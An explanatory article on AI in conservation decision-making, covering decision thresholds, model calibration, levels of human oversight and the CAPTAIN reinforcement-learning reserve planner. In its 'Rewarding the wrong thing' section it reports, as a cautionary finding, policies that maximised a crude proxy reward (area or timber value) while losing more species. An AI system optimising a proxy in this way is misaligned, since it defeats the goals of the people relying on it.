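# Using AI to guide biodiversity conservation decisions, and the risks of relying on it

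## How conservation decisions are made and where models enter

Biodiversity conservation aims to keep species, their populations and their habitats from disappearing. Much of it consists of choices about land, money and staff time, such as which forest to buy, which island to clear of rats, or how many fish a fleet may land. Governments, charities and landowners make these choices with too little money and incomplete knowledge of where species live and why they decline. *10 years of decision-making for biodiversity conservation actions* (Beher, Treml and Wintle, 2024) cites an estimate that more than a million species are threatened with extinction.

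Conservation planning means choosing where and how to spend a limited budget so that as much biodiversity as possible survives. As *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* puts it, "every good thing we do is another good thing we do not". Machine learning now has a part in many of these choices. A machine-learning program finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by a person. This training produces a model, which turns new data into an output such as a species name or a probability. Ecologists have used such methods for decades, mostly to analyse data after the event. During the 2020s, according to *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), people began using model output in day-to-day operations.

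### The parts of a decision

A conservation decision has an objective, a set of possible actions, a prediction of what each action would do, costs, and monitoring of the results. France's decision on how many wolves people may legally shoot has all five. The authorities set the number each year because wolves, which returned to the country in the 1990s, came into conflict with livestock farmers. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) models this decision with real population estimates, as a teaching example rather than advice to the French government.

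The objective is to reduce conflict with farmers while keeping the wolf population above a critical size. The possible actions are different numbers of wolves to shoot. Gimenez and colleagues predicted the effect of each number by simulating next year's population many times, using estimates of the growth rate and current population and including the uncertainty in both. The share of simulations that end below the critical size is the estimated probability of that outcome. Shooting wolves has ethical and political drawbacks, and sparing them means farmers lose animals. Each winter, fieldworkers collect droppings and hairs, laboratories identify individual wolves from the DNA, and statisticians use the results to produce a new population estimate for the next decision.

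Gimenez and colleagues put the trade-off into one line:

$$U(a) = (b - c)\,a - \alpha\,P(N < N_{min})$$

Here *a* is the number of wolves removed, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost of removing one, *N* next year's population and *N*<sub>min</sub> the critical size. The weight α sets how much the risk of falling below that size counts. With α at 100, a 50 percent chance of falling below it counts as a loss of 50 units. If each removal brings a net gain of one unit, shooting ten more wolves is worthwhile only when it raises that chance by less than ten percentage points.

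Biologists can estimate the probability, but they can't derive α from wolf DNA, because it depends on how much the people responsible mind losing the wolves. *Using the R package popharvest to assess the sustainability of offtake*, on software for judging how many birds hunters can take, also separates predicting outcomes from valuing them, and treats confusing the two as a common fault in conservation.

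Published conservation decisions often omit how competing goals were weighed. Beher and colleagues checked 466 published decisions from 2009 to 2018 for five elements: a measurable objective, a link between the action and a specific threat, social or economic goals, an analysis of uncertainty, and an explicit treatment of trade-offs. Only 211 had more than three. Trade-offs appeared in 27 percent, while each of the other elements appeared in 70 to 84 percent. A model that ranks sites doesn't make these trade-offs explicit and can hide them, because the ranking already depends on how someone weighted one species against another.

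### What a model can supply

The simplest thing a model can supply is a detection, which identifies what is in a photograph, a recording or a satellite image. In the British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues use as their case study, volunteers set out sound recorders, a program called BatDetect2 assigns the calls to species, and ecologists check the uncertain ones. The checked records are then used to estimate national population trends. Detections don't show what to do for bats, so people still make almost the whole decision.

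A forecast gives a probability or quantity for something nobody has yet observed, such as next year's wolf population or the chance that farmers will clear a patch of forest. It supplies the prediction part of the decision. A ranking puts candidates in order, such as degraded wetlands in the order an agency should restore them. To produce one, somebody must combine predictions with costs and values.

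A model can also recommend the action. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a program by trial and reward to choose a sequence of actions. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the observed state to an action, such as how much catch to allow given this year's fish survey. The objective and the costs go into the reward before training starts, so a manager who sees only the recommended catch may never learn what they were. Simpler devices can act directly, such as cameras that warn villages when elephants or tigers come near (Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, 2024, *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*).

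### Four ways for a model to mislead

Data scarcity means having too few records of a species, place or outcome to train or test a model reliably. Even for birds, which are well studied, coverage is incomplete. BirdNET, a program that identifies birds by their sounds, covers about 3,000 of the most common species, and Reynolds and colleagues estimate that 75 percent of bird species have yet to be added. They contrast Amazonian birds with Antarctic bryozoans, small colonial sea animals with far fewer records. Scarcity also makes test results imprecise. If ecologists have six records of a frog and hold back two for testing, the model can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent.

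Observation bias arises when records reflect where people looked as well as where the species or threat is. More data of the same kind does not remove it. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a shared archive, holds more than 3.5 billion species records. Yet Gardiner, Cerbone and colleagues point out in *Towards ecologically meaningful foundation models* that most ecological observations come from the Global North and overrepresent birds and some other vertebrates relative to insects, fungi and microbes. The bias can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. *Continental-scale habitat distribution modelling with multimodal earth observation foundation models* (2025) mapped European habitats from satellite data, using records that were denser in central and northern Europe than in the Mediterranean or boreal regions. Its reported accuracy may therefore be too high for the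 thinly recorded regions, even though the test design kept training and test areas apart.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which people use it. For example, a model might learn where a mountain butterfly lives from thirty summers of records. If an agency then uses it to forecast the butterfly's range in summers hotter than any of those thirty, the training data contain no examples of such heat. Gardiner and colleagues report that neural networks can match or beat older statistical methods at mapping species over large areas, but that the advantage often shrinks for rare species and for conditions outside the training data. Image classifiers likewise lose accuracy at camera sites that were not in their training data.

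A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. Suppose a bat classifier gives 200 calls a score of 75 percent. If ecologists check them and find 150 correct, the score is calibrated. If they find 110, the classifier is overconfident. Calibration is separate from skill at ranking. A model that halves every population's true probability of extinction still ranks the populations correctly, so it could work well for choosing the ten most threatened but badly for deciding whether any one of them needs help.

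Scarce data and distribution shift tend to damage calibration. Most widely used neural networks produce a single best estimate with no range around it, and Gardiner and colleagues describe these estimates as overconfident and insensitive to data scarcity. One remedy is to train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Ensembles often give better-calibrated estimates under distribution shift, but they require more computing.

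### Acting on a probability

A small example shows why calibration matters for decisions. An agency must choose whether to protect a population that may be declining. Protection costs 1 unit. Without it, the agency loses 10 units if the population is declining and nothing otherwise. Protection prevents that loss entirely. If the probability of decline is *p*, the average loss without protection is 10*p*, so the agency should protect the population when 10*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* exceeds 0.1. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents.

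| Probability of decline | Expected loss if protected | Expected loss if left alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | Leave alone |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1.5 | Protect |

Suppose the true probability is 0.15 but the agency's model gives 0.05. The agency follows the rule correctly and does not protect the population, because it believes the expected loss is 0.5 when it is actually 1.5. Over a hundred such populations, it would save the 100 units that protection costs and lose about 150.

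The size of a model's error matters less than whether it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the decision threshold. An estimate of 0.3 when the true value is 0.9 is a much larger error, but it does no harm here because the agency protects the population either way. Average accuracy alone doesn't show a manager which kind of error to expect, which is a good reason to follow Ammar and colleagues' advice to set performance thresholds before a model is used and match them to the risk its users will tolerate.

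The threshold also depends on the assumptions. If protection prevents only half of the loss, the threshold is 0.2. The rule applies to each population separately, and the example leaves out the budget. An agency with a hundred populations above the threshold and money for twenty has to rank them.

### Extinction and the cost of waiting

A false positive here is a reported decline that is not happening, and a false negative is a real decline that goes unreported. In the example, a false positive wastes 1 unit and a false negative loses 10, which is 9 more than protection would have cost. Extinction widens that gap, because an agency can make up for a wasted budget in a later year but cannot bring back a species. If the loss is 100 units, the threshold for protection falls to 0.01, or 1 percent. A model then has to distinguish a probability of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent, and checking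 whether it can would take records of hundreds of comparable populations, which rare species seldom have.

Planners have to put a finite weight on extinction, as α does for the wolves, and defend it. If they treated the loss as infinite, any probability of extinction above zero would justify any expense for every species, and the rule would no longer help them choose. They can also use a model in a way that guards against the worse error. The British Bat Survey sets its detection thresholds to miss few bats, accepts more false detections as a result, and relies on experts to remove them.

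An unsure manager will often want more data first, and sometimes that is right. Take the population with a true probability of decline of 0.15, where protecting at once costs 1. Suppose a year-long survey costs 0.2 and establishes whether the population is declining, so that the agency pays for protection only if it is. If a declining population loses 2 of the 10 units during that year, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 + 0.15 × (1 + 2), or 0.65, and the survey is the better choice. If it loses 6 units, the expected cost is 1.25, and the agency should protect at once. A survey competes with other actions for the budget, and researchers have modelled the management of Sumatran tigers in that way. The table of studies in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* lists their options as managing habitat, surveying and doing nothing. *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive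 Management*, which deals with recreation near golden eagle nests, holds that postponing management until experiments are complete is rarely the best course.

The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean, shows the harm that waiting can do. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) traces its decline. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 found a marked fall in numbers, and from 2004 scientists monitored the bat intensively. By 2006 they had documented a fall of more than 80 percent, and the government's scientific committee advised that radical action, possibly including captive breeding, might be necessary. In January 2009 as few as 20 bats remained, and researchers predicted extinction by June unless someone caught the survivors at once. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species and set up an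 expert group, which advised capture on 28 June. The government agreed on 1 July. In August searchers detected one bat but could not catch it. The last recorded call dates from 26 August.

Martin and colleagues write that the bat was "monitored to extinction", though they acknowledge that it may have been beyond saving even in 2006. They compare it with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species in steep decline. In March 2010 an analysis estimated that the parrot would be extinct in the wild within three to five years, and within a day its recovery team had begun to capture young birds for a captive population. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two cases largely to that team, which had the expertise and the standing to turn advice into action. Two cases cannot prove that the team made the difference, and captive breeding does not guarantee recovery in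 the wild. The release of 264 captive-bred parrots between 1994 and 2006 had failed to found a new wild population. Still, the bat's decline was already known, and a better detector would only have confirmed for the minister what scientists were already saying.

### Who approves the action

The harm a wrong model output causes depends partly on how people are involved in acting on it. Under decision support, a person considers the output before deciding and is free to ignore it. With a human in the loop, the system proposes a decision that takes effect only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can stop it or change what it does. Automated action is any action a system takes on its own output without a person's prior approval, whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

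An elephant-warning camera could be used in several ways. It could add each sighting to a map that a warden consults when planning the night's work. It could draft a text message to the village and hold it until an officer approves it. It could send the message at once while an officer watches a screen and cancels false alarms, or send it with nobody on duty. Reducing human control saves time, which matters when the elephant is already in the maize, but it also removes chances to catch mistakes. Human review catches fewer mistakes than one might expect, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

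The terms are not standard across the field. Reynolds and colleagues use "human in the loop" for experts who give feedback while a model is being trained. This feedback is useful, but it does not let anyone veto what the finished model does.

### What researchers expect and fear

Reynolds and colleagues ran a horizon scan, a structured way of collecting and ranking expert guesses about future developments. In July 2024 they convened a panel of 18 conservation scientists and nine specialists in computing and AI. The panel gathered 104 ideas for using AI in conservation, and each member scored every idea on a combination of its likely impact and its chance of happening. The highest-ranked ideas were discussed and scored again at a workshop, after which 21 remained.

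Many of the 21 uses on the list are ways to observe more wildlife, such as counting animals by recognising individuals from photographs or calls, finding undescribed species in images, and listening for whales through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. Others are more directly involved in decisions, such as setting priorities for habitat restoration, predicting deforestation, assessing extinction risk faster, and giving advice with language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. The list is the informed opinion of people who were asked where AI could help, and the panel accepts that a different group might have chosen differently.

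The panel worried more about institutions than about accuracy. Money and leadership could shift from fieldwork to wealthy organisations that can afford AI, and field skills could fade. The panel used the term AI colonialism for data flowing from the Global South to data centres in the North, with instructions about how to manage land coming back. Poachers could use the tools that locate rare animals. Researchers could also train new models on the outputs of biased ones, so that poorly studied species fare worse with each round. The panel added that cameras on fishing boats can record the accidental killing of seabirds but will achieve little unless a regulator follows up. The pipistrelle case also showed that monitoring achieves little without action.

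A more recent proposal addresses the fragmentation of ecological data. *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI in ecology*, a University of Oxford announcement of 6 November 2026, describes an article that grew out of a four-day workshop at the university in September 2025. The article proposes ecological foundation models. A foundation model is trained once on a very large and varied body of data, and users then adapt it to particular tasks with much less data. An ecological one would learn from genetic sequences, satellite images, sound recordings, sightings and records of which species interact. In the university's example, the model would predict which flowers a little-studied pollinator visits, based on its relatives, body form and range, and the known habits of other pollinators.

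Gardiner and colleagues, whose preprint comes from the same collaboration, describe how this might work. Separate components would convert each kind of data into a common numerical form, so that a bird's call, photograph and DNA get similar representations. The model would be trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the data, which suits records that already have many gaps. It would carry a measure of its uncertainty through every step, and its developers would test its accuracy, its calibration and its performance on data that differ from the training data.

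None of this exists as a finished system, and Gardiner and colleagues state that nobody has yet built a complete ecological foundation model. They also give a reason to expect slow progress on forecasts. In a competition to predict water temperature and dissolved oxygen in lakes, which are among the better-instrumented systems in ecology, only a minority of the entries that gave probabilities beat the simple baseline forecasts.

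## Choosing land to protect: the CAPTAIN planning system

In the 2022 Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, nearly 200 countries promised to protect 30 percent of the world's land and sea by 2030. The agreement also asks that protected areas represent the full range of ecosystems, which is harder to measure than area. Cornwall (2026), in *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, reports that scientists have found millions of acres of conservation land that earlier tallies missed, including sacred sites and watershed reserves. The world may therefore reach 30 percent without protecting the full range of ecosystems.

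### Why the richest sites can be the wrong choice

Suppose an agency can afford two of three sites. Site A holds species 1, 2, 3 and 4, site B holds 1, 2 and 3, and site C holds 5 and 6. Buying A and C protects all six species, while buying A and B, the two sites with the most species, protects only four because every species in B also lives in A. Planners value a site by the species it adds to those already protected elsewhere, a principle called complementarity. B's value falls from three species to none once the agency owns A.

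Adding sites one at a time by complementarity works better than ranking them by richness, but it can still miss the best plan. Suppose an agency can protect two sites, and its choices are site A from the previous example, D, which holds species 1, 2 and 5, and E, which holds species 3, 4 and 6. If it starts with A, the richest, either of the others adds only one species, for a total of five. D and E together hold all six. Being sure of finding the best plan requires comparing whole plans, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sites from a hundred.

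### What Marxan optimises

Marxan is the program that planners use most for this problem. Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing*, put its reach at 184 countries. A planner divides a region into units, gives each a cost, and sets a target for every species, such as 10 percent of its range. Marxan then looks for the cheapest set of units that meets the targets:

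$$\text{minimise } \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_{ij}\,x_i \ge T_j \ \text{ for every species } j$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the plan includes unit *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the unit's cost, *r*<sub>ij</sub> is how much of species *j*'s habitat it contains, and *T*<sub>j</sub> is the target. Complementarity needs no separate term because once a species has reached its target, more of its habitat adds cost but no benefit.

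The usual search method is simulated annealing, which starts from a set of units and changes it one unit at a time. It keeps every change that improves the plan and, early in the search, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre plan that no single change can improve. Users set a penalty for missing a target and, if they want compact reserves, another for scattered ones. Annealing often finds a good plan, but it doesn't show how far that plan is from the best one.

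Marxan also uses the species, threats and costs as they stand when the planner runs it, so a planner who expects them to change has to update the data and run it again. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) presents CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), a program designed to plan for a landscape that keeps changing.

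### How CAPTAIN works

CAPTAIN uses reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts. Its developers train it on a simulated forest, because a species lost in a failed attempt on a real one would stay lost. In an interview with The Conversation, Daniele Silvestro, the biologist who leads the work, compared the training to a video game in which the player places protected areas and scores a point for each species saved.

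The simulated landscape is a grid of cells, each holding individuals of many species that die, reproduce and spread to neighbouring cells. As the simulation runs, people disturb more of the landscape, which raises death rates and lowers the number of individuals a cell can support. The climate also warms, and species differ in how well they tolerate each pressure. Protecting a block of cells (five by five in the main experiments) immediately cuts disturbance there to a low level and keeps it low, but doesn't stop the warming.

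A monitoring step reduces each block to a few numbers called features, which the program receives instead of the whole landscape. Features include how many of the block's species are not found in any other protected block, how many of its species are rare, and what it costs relative to the remaining budget. The developers built complementarity into the first of these. They left out each species' sensitivity to disturbance because measuring it in the field for thousands of species would be impractical, but repeated surveys can reveal it indirectly through changes in abundance.

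A small neural network turns the features of each block into a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Three blocks with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, the program draws a block at random with these probabilities, so it sometimes tries the less promising ones, which is called exploration. After training, it picks the block with the highest probability. Every block goes through the same network, so the network can score a map of any size, but it has no information about where a block lies unless a feature supplies it.

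Protecting a block uses part of a fixed budget, and more disturbed land costs more. In most of the experiments, the program can protect one block per time step until the budget runs out. The reward is the total value of the species that survive to the end. If every species has the same value, the policy with the fewest extinctions earns the highest reward.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how features become scores. The program makes several copies of the network, changes the weights of each copy slightly at random, and runs a full simulation with each. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that did better than the recent average. In simplified form, for one weight *w*:

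$$w_{new} = w + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(R_p - \bar{R})\,\varepsilon_p$$

Here *P* is the number of copies, ε<sub>p</sub> the random change in copy *p*, *R*<sub>p</sub> its reward, *R̄* the running average reward, and λ the learning rate, which Silvestro and colleagues set at 0.1. Suppose the weight *w* is 0.5 and the running average is 420 species saved. A copy with 0.1 added saves 430, and a copy with 0.1 subtracted saves 410. Each contributes 1 to the sum, so their average is 1, and multiplying by λ raises the weight by 0.1 to 0.6. Repeating this for many rounds produces the trained policy.

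To use the policy on a real place, a planner replaces the simulated grid with maps of species and costs, computes the same features and runs the trained network on them.

### What the simulations found

Silvestro and colleagues tested the trained policies on 250 simulated landscapes. The budget and block size stayed the same, but the species, the spread of disturbance and the changes in climate differed. The baseline was a policy that protected blocks at random. The team compared three ways of gathering data.

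| Monitoring | What surveyors record | Average gain over random protection | Simulations in which it beat random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, at every step | Species and their abundance | 26% | 97.2% |
| Citizen science, at every step | Presence or absence, with some errors | 24.9% | 97.2% |
| Full, once at the start | Species and their abundance | 20% | 91.2% |

Silvestro and colleagues describe the gains as additional species protected, but their chart shows them as reductions in species loss. By the chart's measure, the best policy would lose 74 species for every 100 lost under random protection.

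Frequent rough surveys did better than one perfect survey in the simulation. This suits the many regions that have volunteers but few professional surveyors. However, the simulation used the same cost for every kind of monitoring, so it can't show which gives the best value. The developers also chose what kind of errors the surveys contained, and real volunteers may make different ones, such as leaving whole districts unvisited.

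In one simulation, the policy chose ten blocks that together contained 447 species, more than any of 10,000 random selections of ten, although it left out several of the most species-rich blocks. Only 421 species survived to the end of the simulation, and warming eliminated some species inside the protected areas.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

In another experiment, Silvestro and colleagues changed only the reward, basing it on the number of cells protected, regardless of what lived in them. The new policy protected 27.6 percent more cells than random choice by buying the cheapest ones, but on average it also lost 13.6 percent more species.

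The simulator's land prices may explain this. Land costs more where people disturb it more, so cheap land is mostly land that few people disturb. Suppose a lightly disturbed block costs 1 and a heavily disturbed one costs 4. With a budget of 12, a policy rewarded for area buys twelve lightly disturbed blocks, where protection changes little. The same money could have protected three heavily disturbed blocks where species were about to disappear.

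Species losses under the area policy varied widely between simulations and were not statistically different from losses under random choice. Buying as much land as possible therefore appears to have saved no more species than choosing blocks at random, and may have saved fewer. A policy rewarded for the commercial value of surviving species, such as the price of their timber, did better than random choice but reduced species loss by only 10.9 percent, because it protected a few valuable species at the expense of many others.

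In both experiments, the policy became good at what its reward measured, and anyone who checked only that measure would have called it a success. Governments can make the same mistake without using AI. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure* that a country short of money could meet the 30 percent target most easily by protecting its cheapest land. They add that companies often report their effects on nature using equally crude measures.

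Planning for biodiversity doesn't have to mean abandoning other goals. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity*, a preprint, applies CAPTAIN to choosing land for reforestation, where buyers of carbon credits pay for stored carbon. In its simulations, giving biodiversity even a low to moderate weight greatly helped threatened species, with a relatively smaller loss of stored carbon.

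Leaving something out of the objective matters as much as setting the wrong weights. *Future-proofing agrobiodiversity* (2026) covers the wild relatives of European crops, which breeders may need to adapt crops to a harsher climate. A plan based only on where 186 of these plants grow today protected less than half the variety of growing conditions for 35 of them. A plan that also accounted for that variety and for future shifts in where the plants grow cut the number to 10.

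### Comparisons with Marxan

In the 2022 simulations, CAPTAIN and Marxan had the same budget. When both spent it all in one step, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64 percent of the 250 runs, with an average improvement of 9.2 percent. When both added one block per time step and CAPTAIN received fresh surveys at each step, it lost fewer species in 77.2 percent of the runs, with an average improvement of 18.5 percent.

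The test on real maps covered 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar, which was divided into 22,394 units of five by five kilometres. The budget covered at most 10 percent of the units, and the target was to protect at least 10 percent of every species' range. Silvestro and colleagues did not know how well each species withstands disturbance, so they gave each one a random sensitivity between 0 and 1. The probability that a species was present in a unit was 1 minus the product of its sensitivity and the unit's disturbance. For example, a species with a sensitivity of 0.8 had a 60 percent chance of being present in a unit with a disturbance of 0.5.

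The researchers repeated the draw 50 times and ran CAPTAIN and Marxan on each version. CAPTAIN's plan met the target for every species in 34 versions (68 percent), while Marxan's did so in at most one (2 percent). The median share of a species' range inside protected units was 22 percent with CAPTAIN and 14 percent with Marxan. CAPTAIN's network had trained only on simulated landscapes, so it worked on a real map without further training.

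The 68 and 2 percent figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because a plan that adequately protects 1,516 species and narrowly misses the last one counts as a failure, just like a plan that misses hundreds. The difference in median range is a better guide, and CAPTAIN also does clearly better on that measure.

### Was Marxan a strong opponent?

By default, Marxan finds the cheapest plan that meets a set of targets. Silvestro and colleagues needed it to find the best plan within a fixed budget, so they added a penalty for overspending. Other researchers have adapted Marxan in similar ways.

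Exact integer programming is a stronger competitor to CAPTAIN than Marxan is. It finds exact solutions to the kind of problem Marxan solves approximately, by ruling out whole groups of plans at once after proving that none of them can beat the best plan found so far. It ends with a plan that is proven to be the best possible. The free package prioritizr gives planners access to such solvers and, according to its *Package overview*, supports a broad range of objectives and constraints.

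Schuster and colleagues compared the two approaches on 27,250 square kilometres of the Pacific coast of Canada and the United States, using maps of 72 bird species and assessed land prices. The exact plans were 12 to 30 percent cheaper than Marxan's. With a target of 30 percent of each species' habitat, they saved $55 million, enough to protect another 961 hectares. Marxan did reasonably well on small problems but less well as the number of units and species grew. Tuning it for the hardest case took more than five days, while the fastest exact solver needed 30 seconds and no tuning.

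The 2022 paper has no such comparison, so some of CAPTAIN's lead may come from annealing being a weak method. The Madagascar task was a one-step choice with known inputs, so it can be written as an integer program that chooses which units to protect within a fixed budget to meet as many targets as possible. On that problem, CAPTAIN could at best equal a proven optimum, perhaps in less time, since Madagascar has about twenty times as many species as the Pacific study.

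The case for CAPTAIN is stronger when decisions come one after another and the landscape changes between them. Stochastic dynamic programming, the classic exact method for such problems, finds the best action for every possible state of the system. Ten species that are each present or absent in ten places give 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, far too many to list. Reinforcement learning avoids listing them by training on simulated histories. The 18.5 percent improvement in the stepwise test supports this argument, though the comparison was again with Marxan.

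### What a simulator cannot establish

CAPTAIN's developers wrote the rules of the simulated world, trained the policy in it and then tested the policy on new landscapes that followed the same rules. Success in these tests shows that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps, but it is little evidence that real trees die and spread as the simulated ones do. One especially optimistic rule is that protection reduces disturbance immediately and permanently, whereas a real reserve may have no wardens, or loggers may move to the forest next door.

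The Madagascar test measured how much of each tree species' range fell inside the plan, not whether the species would survive there. The ranges came from models of where each species could live, adjusted with random sensitivities. If the range maps are wrong, for instance because botanists have collected mostly near roads, CAPTAIN and Marxan are both wrong in the same places, and comparing them can't reveal the error. A direct test of survival would choose reserves by different methods, follow them for decades and count what survived. A more practical test would give a program the records available in, say, 1990 and check its plan against later losses.

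### Planning for bad outcomes

A policy that does well on average can still fail badly in the worst futures. Suppose four climate futures are equally likely. Plan X loses 2 species in three of them and 30 in the fourth, an average of 9. Plan Y loses 10 in all four. Plan X has the lower average loss, but a planner who judges plans by the worst quarter of outcomes would choose Y because it loses 10 species there instead of 30.

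Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tried to build this caution into CAPTAIN in *Beyond Expected Value*. The original training method scores only complete simulations, so its scores don't show which of many purchases saved a species. They replaced it with a method that uses a critic, a second network that estimates the reward still to come, so that training can evaluate each step. A distributional critic predicts the whole spread of outcomes, not just the average as an ordinary critic does, so a planner can train the policy on the bad ones.

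Quintero Ossa and colleagues ran the new version on maps of 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a limit of 17,000 protected cells. The model projected each species' category on the Red List, the international register of extinction risk. Without protection, 72 species ended as Endangered or Critically Endangered. The original training method cut this to 9 when choosing 1,000 cells at a time and to 5 when choosing 50. The new versions ended with 5 to 7. The researchers concluded that most of the gain came from choosing fewer cells at a time. The main advantage of the new training method was speed, as it took about 19 hours compared with 58 for the original.

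Training on the worst quarter of simulations brought no clear benefit, because there were hardly any bad outcomes to learn from. It left two species Endangered, while training on all the simulations left none, though slightly fewer species fell into the milder categories. Every run used the same climate scenario, and the random disturbances were so mild that each policy's final counts were identical in all ten test runs. Each policy was also trained only once, so small differences between them could be chance. Planners who want protection against bad futures first need simulations that include them, for example by using several climate scenarios and severe marine heatwaves.

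The plans varied more than their scores. The distributional critic's plan differed by 48 percent from each of the plans from the other two methods that worked in steps of 50 cells, yet all three protected the most threatened species about equally well. When very different plans score nearly the same, a planner can choose among them based on factors the model leaves out.

### Who has used it

The published applications of CAPTAIN are tests and proposals, and none describes an agency that has drawn a boundary on its advice. Silvestro told The Conversation that the Madagascar work showed the technology could handle real data, and that he hoped it could guide planning. The program picked out areas including the Sava region, where Marojejy National Park has existed for many years. That agreement is reassuring, but planners had already found the place without CAPTAIN. *Use of Artificial Intelligence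 to Assist Marine Spatial Planning* (Guevara, Rowden and Silvestro, 2025) reports that CAPTAIN could drastically change where New Zealand puts marine reserves, but describes the study as a proof of concept.

Conservation groups have used older methods in practice. The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, has used Marxan since 2012 to design zones for Indonesia's Savu Sea Marine National Park, according to Marxan's website. Carleton University researchers built a tool called Sites with the Nature Conservancy of Canada, which had asked for help deciding where to spend its limited funds. These examples show that planners found the tools usable, but not that the plans saved more species than the planners would have saved unaided.

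CAPTAIN's developers also have a stake in it. The 2022 paper declares no competing interests. By 2026 Silvestro, Stefano Goria and Alexandre Antonelli listed Captain Technologies Ltd, a London company, among their affiliations. The package's licence on the download page of The Captain Project's *Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence* prohibits commercial use and the distribution of modified versions without permission. Most of the evidence for the program comes from its developers, so an independent comparison with an exact solver would add more than another test by them.

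### The case against priority maps

Some critics object to global priority maps themselves, and better optimisation doesn't resolve their objections. Wyborn and Evans (2021), in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, counted more than 150 scientific articles since 2000 that mapped conservation priorities for the whole planet, and found that countries rarely use such maps in their national strategies. They argue that the maps misrepresent the many regions where data are thin, and that putting data from everywhere into a uniform format removes local differences. The maps can also include only knowledge that fits in a data layer, which favours Western science over Indigenous and local knowledge. They look neutral but reflect the choices of their makers, who often work at wealthy Western institutions.

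Neugarten, Pinto-Ledezma and colleagues, in *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge*, replied that planners don't have to choose between local and global methods. They agreed that conservation has to start locally, but argued that combining information from every scale would be more useful than relying on either kind alone. Local information is usually missing from conservation plans. Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, cites a review of 2,456 planning case studies, only 6 percent of which considered social factors. He argues that politicians and residents may see a finished scientific plan as a transfer of power to scientists, and that planners should offer them several scenarios to negotiate over.

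CAPTAIN's Madagascar map covers one country, so the criticism of global scale applies to it less. It is still fully open to the criticism that data layers leave out some of what matters about a place. The program received tree ranges and a cost figure based on disturbance, and neither could show that a forest contains a burial ground or feeds a village in the dry season.

### Learning from the people who live there

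CAPTAIN's developers accept much of this. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a preprint revised in August 2026, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose a method that companies already use to train chatbots. People judge the program's output, and their judgements become part of the reward. CAPTAIN would first produce a plan from biological and cost data. Residents would respond to it in workshops, citizens' juries or surveys, and CAPTAIN would train again using their responses. This would repeat until the plan was acceptable.

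The responses have to be converted into numbers. Residents could compare two plans at a time, and a statistical model would give each plan a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one plan to the other. If three quarters prefer plan P to plan Q, P's score is higher by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of three. Residents could also mark places on a map, such as a hunting ground or a sacred site, which the program would turn into zones of higher or lower reward. A language model would convert written and spoken comments into numbers.

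A weight, α, sets how much the feedback counts relative to the biological goals. Suppose plan P scores 10 for biodiversity and 2 with residents, while plan Q scores 8 and 6. If the total reward is the biodiversity score plus α times the residents' score, P has the higher total when α is below 0.5 and Q has the higher total when it is above. When α is zero, the consultation has no effect on the plan. Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying α to show the losses in species and local support at each value. Somebody still has to choose α, just as French officials have to decide how much the risk to wolves should count.

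The residents' score is itself a problem when residents disagree. Silvestro and colleagues warn of elite capture, in which the loudest or best-connected people determine what the program learns. Giving poorer or displaced groups more weight in an average helps only partly. If herders want a reserve at the north end of a valley and fishers want it at the south end, an average preference may put it in the middle, where neither group wants it. An average can also hide a serious loss to one group behind a large gain to another, as in this invented example with scores out of ten:

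| Plan | Fishers | Herders | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| South | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The average favours North, which is close to the worst possible plan for the herders. Silvestro and colleagues propose choosing the plan whose least-satisfied group is best off:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_i R_i(\pi)$$

Here π is a plan and *R*<sub>i</sub> is its score with group *i*. This rule picks Mixed. They add that when divisions are deep, no plan will please everyone, and the program should give people several tolerable plans to debate.

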